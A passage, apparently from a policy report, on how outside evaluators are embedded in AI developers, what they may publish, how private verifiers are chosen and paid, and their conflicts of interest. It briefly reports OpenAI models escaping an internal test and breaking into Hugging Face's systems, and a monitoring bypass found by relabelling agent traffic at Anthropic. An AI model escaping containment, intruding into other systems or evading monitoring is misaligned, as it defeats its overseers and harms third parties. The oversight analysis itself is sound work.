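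### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators have tested nearly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the most serious incident of the year. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before any release. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is an evaluator that hopes to work inside developers, but the timing of the incident supports it.

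*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative, in which evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee. METR was the first to try this, in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. An outsider testing the finished model could not have found this.

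In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators permanently, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised employee-level access as well. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that asks each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* found no settled answers on who would pay the evaluators, what they would see or who they would report to.

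In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised. METR's first assessment at OpenAI, for example, covers a single training run, although METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to something broader.

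In all these cases the developer moves first, because it decides whom to admit and on what terms. An embedded evaluator, who is always present, may catch more than an inspector who visits 60% of the time. But the embedded evaluator cannot impose the fine or the forced repair of the running example, and the developer may lose less from bad publicity alone than it would spend on the safety work.

Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that a senior employee be formally accountable for responding to evaluators' serious findings, that unresolved concerns go to the board, and that the worst ones eventually go to a government body. METR's report on its pilot describes no such procedure, though Anthropic acted quickly on some of the findings.

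They also compare ways of timing the visits. If the developer decides when to invite evaluators, it may do so when it expects good results. Surprise visits come closest to the inspection game, and inspectors of nuclear material, medicines and restaurants all use them. Developers may not accept surprise visits voluntarily, partly because they need time to arrange security. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, which suits systems that change every few weeks. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant.

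Permanent evaluators have regular contact with the people they evaluate and may come to share their views. Charnock et al. suggest rotating evaluators, requiring a waiting period before they take jobs with developers, and having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. Because so few people are qualified, the review looks the easiest to arrange.

### What the evaluators may publish

None of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues examined had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, so all 12 scored zero on this point. Anthropic was among them despite scoring 77% overall on the transparency of evaluation results, which shows that a company can promise to publish a lot and still control what others publish about it.

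Practice has since gone beyond those frameworks, though unevenly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models. METR did not need the companies' approval for the report as a whole, but each company approved which of its non-public information could appear. The table shows the terms of some later arrangements.

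| Assessor and developer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, after the Hugging Face incident | Six days on site, without being able to query the model involved | OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work |
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers with access close to that of employees | Anthropic cannot block reports and may ask for removals only in narrow categories |
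| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Only with Anthropic's permission |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including evidence |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes Anthropic's terms for three tiers of evaluator. METR, so far the only evaluator in the top tier, may publish without approval. Evaluators in the middle tier may too, but they see less. If Anthropic removes something, METR may say so publicly and say whether it agrees with the reason, which makes it harder for Anthropic to pass off an embarrassing finding as a trade secret.

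Under an unusual clause in Apollo's agreement, if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. Readers could learn something from a refusal, as they can from a developer's silence about its test results, but only if OpenAI does not refuse routinely.

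Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of publication: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with evidence. They also discuss an exit clause, which would let the developer block publication of the findings but not of the fact that a review took place. They recommend that detailed reports be published at least every quarter and that the evaluator control the text.

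The theory of unravelling suggests that even a bare statement that a review took place can be informative. Suppose that 30% of developers have a serious problem, that a review always finds it, and that developers block every such report. Suppose also that 20% of the good reports go unpublished for innocent reasons such as security. Out of 100 reviews, 30 bad reports and 14 good ones then stay unpublished. A reader who knows that a review took place and sees no findings should put the chance of a serious problem at 30/44, or 68%, up from 30%.

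If only half of the 100 developers host a review and nobody knows which, 72 developers are silent and 30 of those have a serious problem, so a reader would estimate only a 42% chance that a silent developer has one. Announcing each review in advance makes suppression much easier to notice, even if the developer keeps its veto. Readers still have to infer a problem from silence, and Charnock and colleagues fear that some will instead take the mere existence of a review as a sign of safety.

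### Who should choose a private verifier?

Some governments want the law to require checks by private organisations. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to retain a third party every year to independently audit their compliance. This is one of the few arrangements that fix how often checks take place. But developers know when to expect the audit, and the wording suggests that they will choose and pay the auditor.

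Other proposals add a licence. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators, whom the developers must pay. Dean Ball supports a similar scheme, and the non-profit Fathom has turned his version into model legislation. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law and AI also carries, describes how far the idea has spread:

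- The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers who report to federal overseers.
- Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five approved verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without protecting it completely.
- California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of an accredited private body. The bill failed, but the essay expects similar proposals to return.

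The essay's objection is that developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers, who would then profit from being easy to satisfy. Supporters answer that direct government regulation would be worse, because legislators and agencies understand the systems less well than the companies that build them, and rules fixed in advance soon go out of date. They add that private verifiers are closer to the technology, that competition gives them a reason to improve their methods, and that the government can hold them to account through their licences.

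How much the licence helps depends on what a verifier stands to lose. Suppose that a verifier has five clients and earns 1 per round from each. With a discount factor of 0.9, each client's future business is worth 9. One client has cut corners. It offers 6, everything it saved, for a false certificate, and will go to another verifier if it doesn't get one. The government discovers a false certificate with probability *r* and then withdraws the licence. Honesty pays if

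36 > 45(1 − *r*) + 6, so *r* > 1/3

If the government assigned verifiers, the client could not leave. An honest verifier would then keep all five clients, and a 13% chance of discovery would be enough:

45 > 45(1 − *r*) + 6, so *r* > 0.13

So the licence can work even when developers choose their verifiers, but the government has to discover false certificates much more often. A verifier whose only client is free to leave would accept payment for a false certificate even if discovery were certain, because honesty would also end its business. The market for frontier AI has few clients, which counts against the supporters' scheme in its simplest form. Random assignment in Gujarat removed the threat of a client leaving, and nothing in the case for licensed verifiers seems to rule out random assignment.

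A liability shield increases what a developer gains from a lenient verifier. Suppose that skipping safety work saves a developer 6 but exposes it to lawsuits that cost 4 on average. Without a shield, a lenient verifier saves the developer only 2. With a complete shield, the saving is 6. Connecticut's partial protection is safer in this respect.

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that approves a dangerous developer has to pay for the damage. In the running example, a lax deal is worthwhile only if the supervisor bears less than 7 of the harm, so an insurer that covered the full 20 would have no reason to make one. But if the 20 stands for a 1% chance of a disaster costing 2,000, the insurer must be able to pay more than 700 for its expected loss to exceed 7. An insurer that could pay only 500 before going bankrupt would have an expected loss of 5, so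 the lax deal would be worthwhile again. Insurance should therefore work better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes. It also requires somebody to trace the damage to the developer.

The two sides agree on more than the argument suggests. Ball and a member of Fathom contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues, though contributors did not necessarily endorse every proposal in it. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and for an oversight body like the one the US created for financial auditors. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a government can watch the verifiers closely enough to let developers choose among them.

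### Dependence without evidence of collusion

Evaluators depend on developers in several ways. Hatheway notes that METR receives computing credits from the laboratories it works with, although it also publishes its findings. More unusually, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is mildly reassuring about Goodfire's motives, but an evaluator that a developer might buy has a reason to please that developer.

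Accenture, a consulting firm, has the clearest conflict of interest. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. As Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture could lose far more than an evaluation fee if its relationship with Anthropic deteriorated. But its many other clients might stop trusting its audits after a scandal, which also gives it a reason to evaluate Anthropic rigorously.

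Evaluators also depend on what employees will tell them. In October, OpenAI fired three people, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, evaluators will miss more if employees stop talking to them, even if they have made no deal with the developer to be lax.

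None of this is evidence that an evaluator hid a finding or agreed not to look. METR described serious weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and investigated OpenAI's worst incident, which a captured supervisor seems unlikely to have done. This is only modest reassurance, because the developers had a say in what METR could publish, and a suppressed finding would not appear in a published report. Supervisors have reasons to be lenient, but too few cases have been published so far to tell whether they have been.

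### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who moves first? | Can the supervisor bind itself? | Who selects and pays it? | What can it impose? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The EU, by law | The law fixes its powers but not how often it inspects | The EU | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, limits on market access | That it sent requests, their subjects and some recipients |
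| US voluntary testing | The government sets the criteria, then developers decide whether to join | Outsiders know of no rule to hold it to | The US government | Nothing through the agreements, but the government has used export controls | Neither criteria nor results, by Londoño's account |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers, by granting access | Only while access lasts | The UK government | No penalties | Its own reports and extracts in system cards |
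| White House accord | Developers, by promising | The accord is voluntary | Each developer finds its own evaluator | Nothing | Each developer decides |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by setting terms | It has ongoing access and a right to publish | Anthropic selects it; funding rules for evaluators remain unsettled | Bad publicity | METR's reports, with narrow removals |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI, by setting terms | Within the agreed assessments | OpenAI selects them | Bad publicity | Varies; Apollo will publish two reports |
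| Illinois' SB 315 | The state, by law | The law requires an audit every year | The developer retains the auditor | A finding that the developer broke the rules | The developer's safety framework |
| Licensed verifiers | The state, through licences | Depends on the terms of the licence | Usually the developer | Refusal of a certificate, which can cost legal protection | Varies between proposals |
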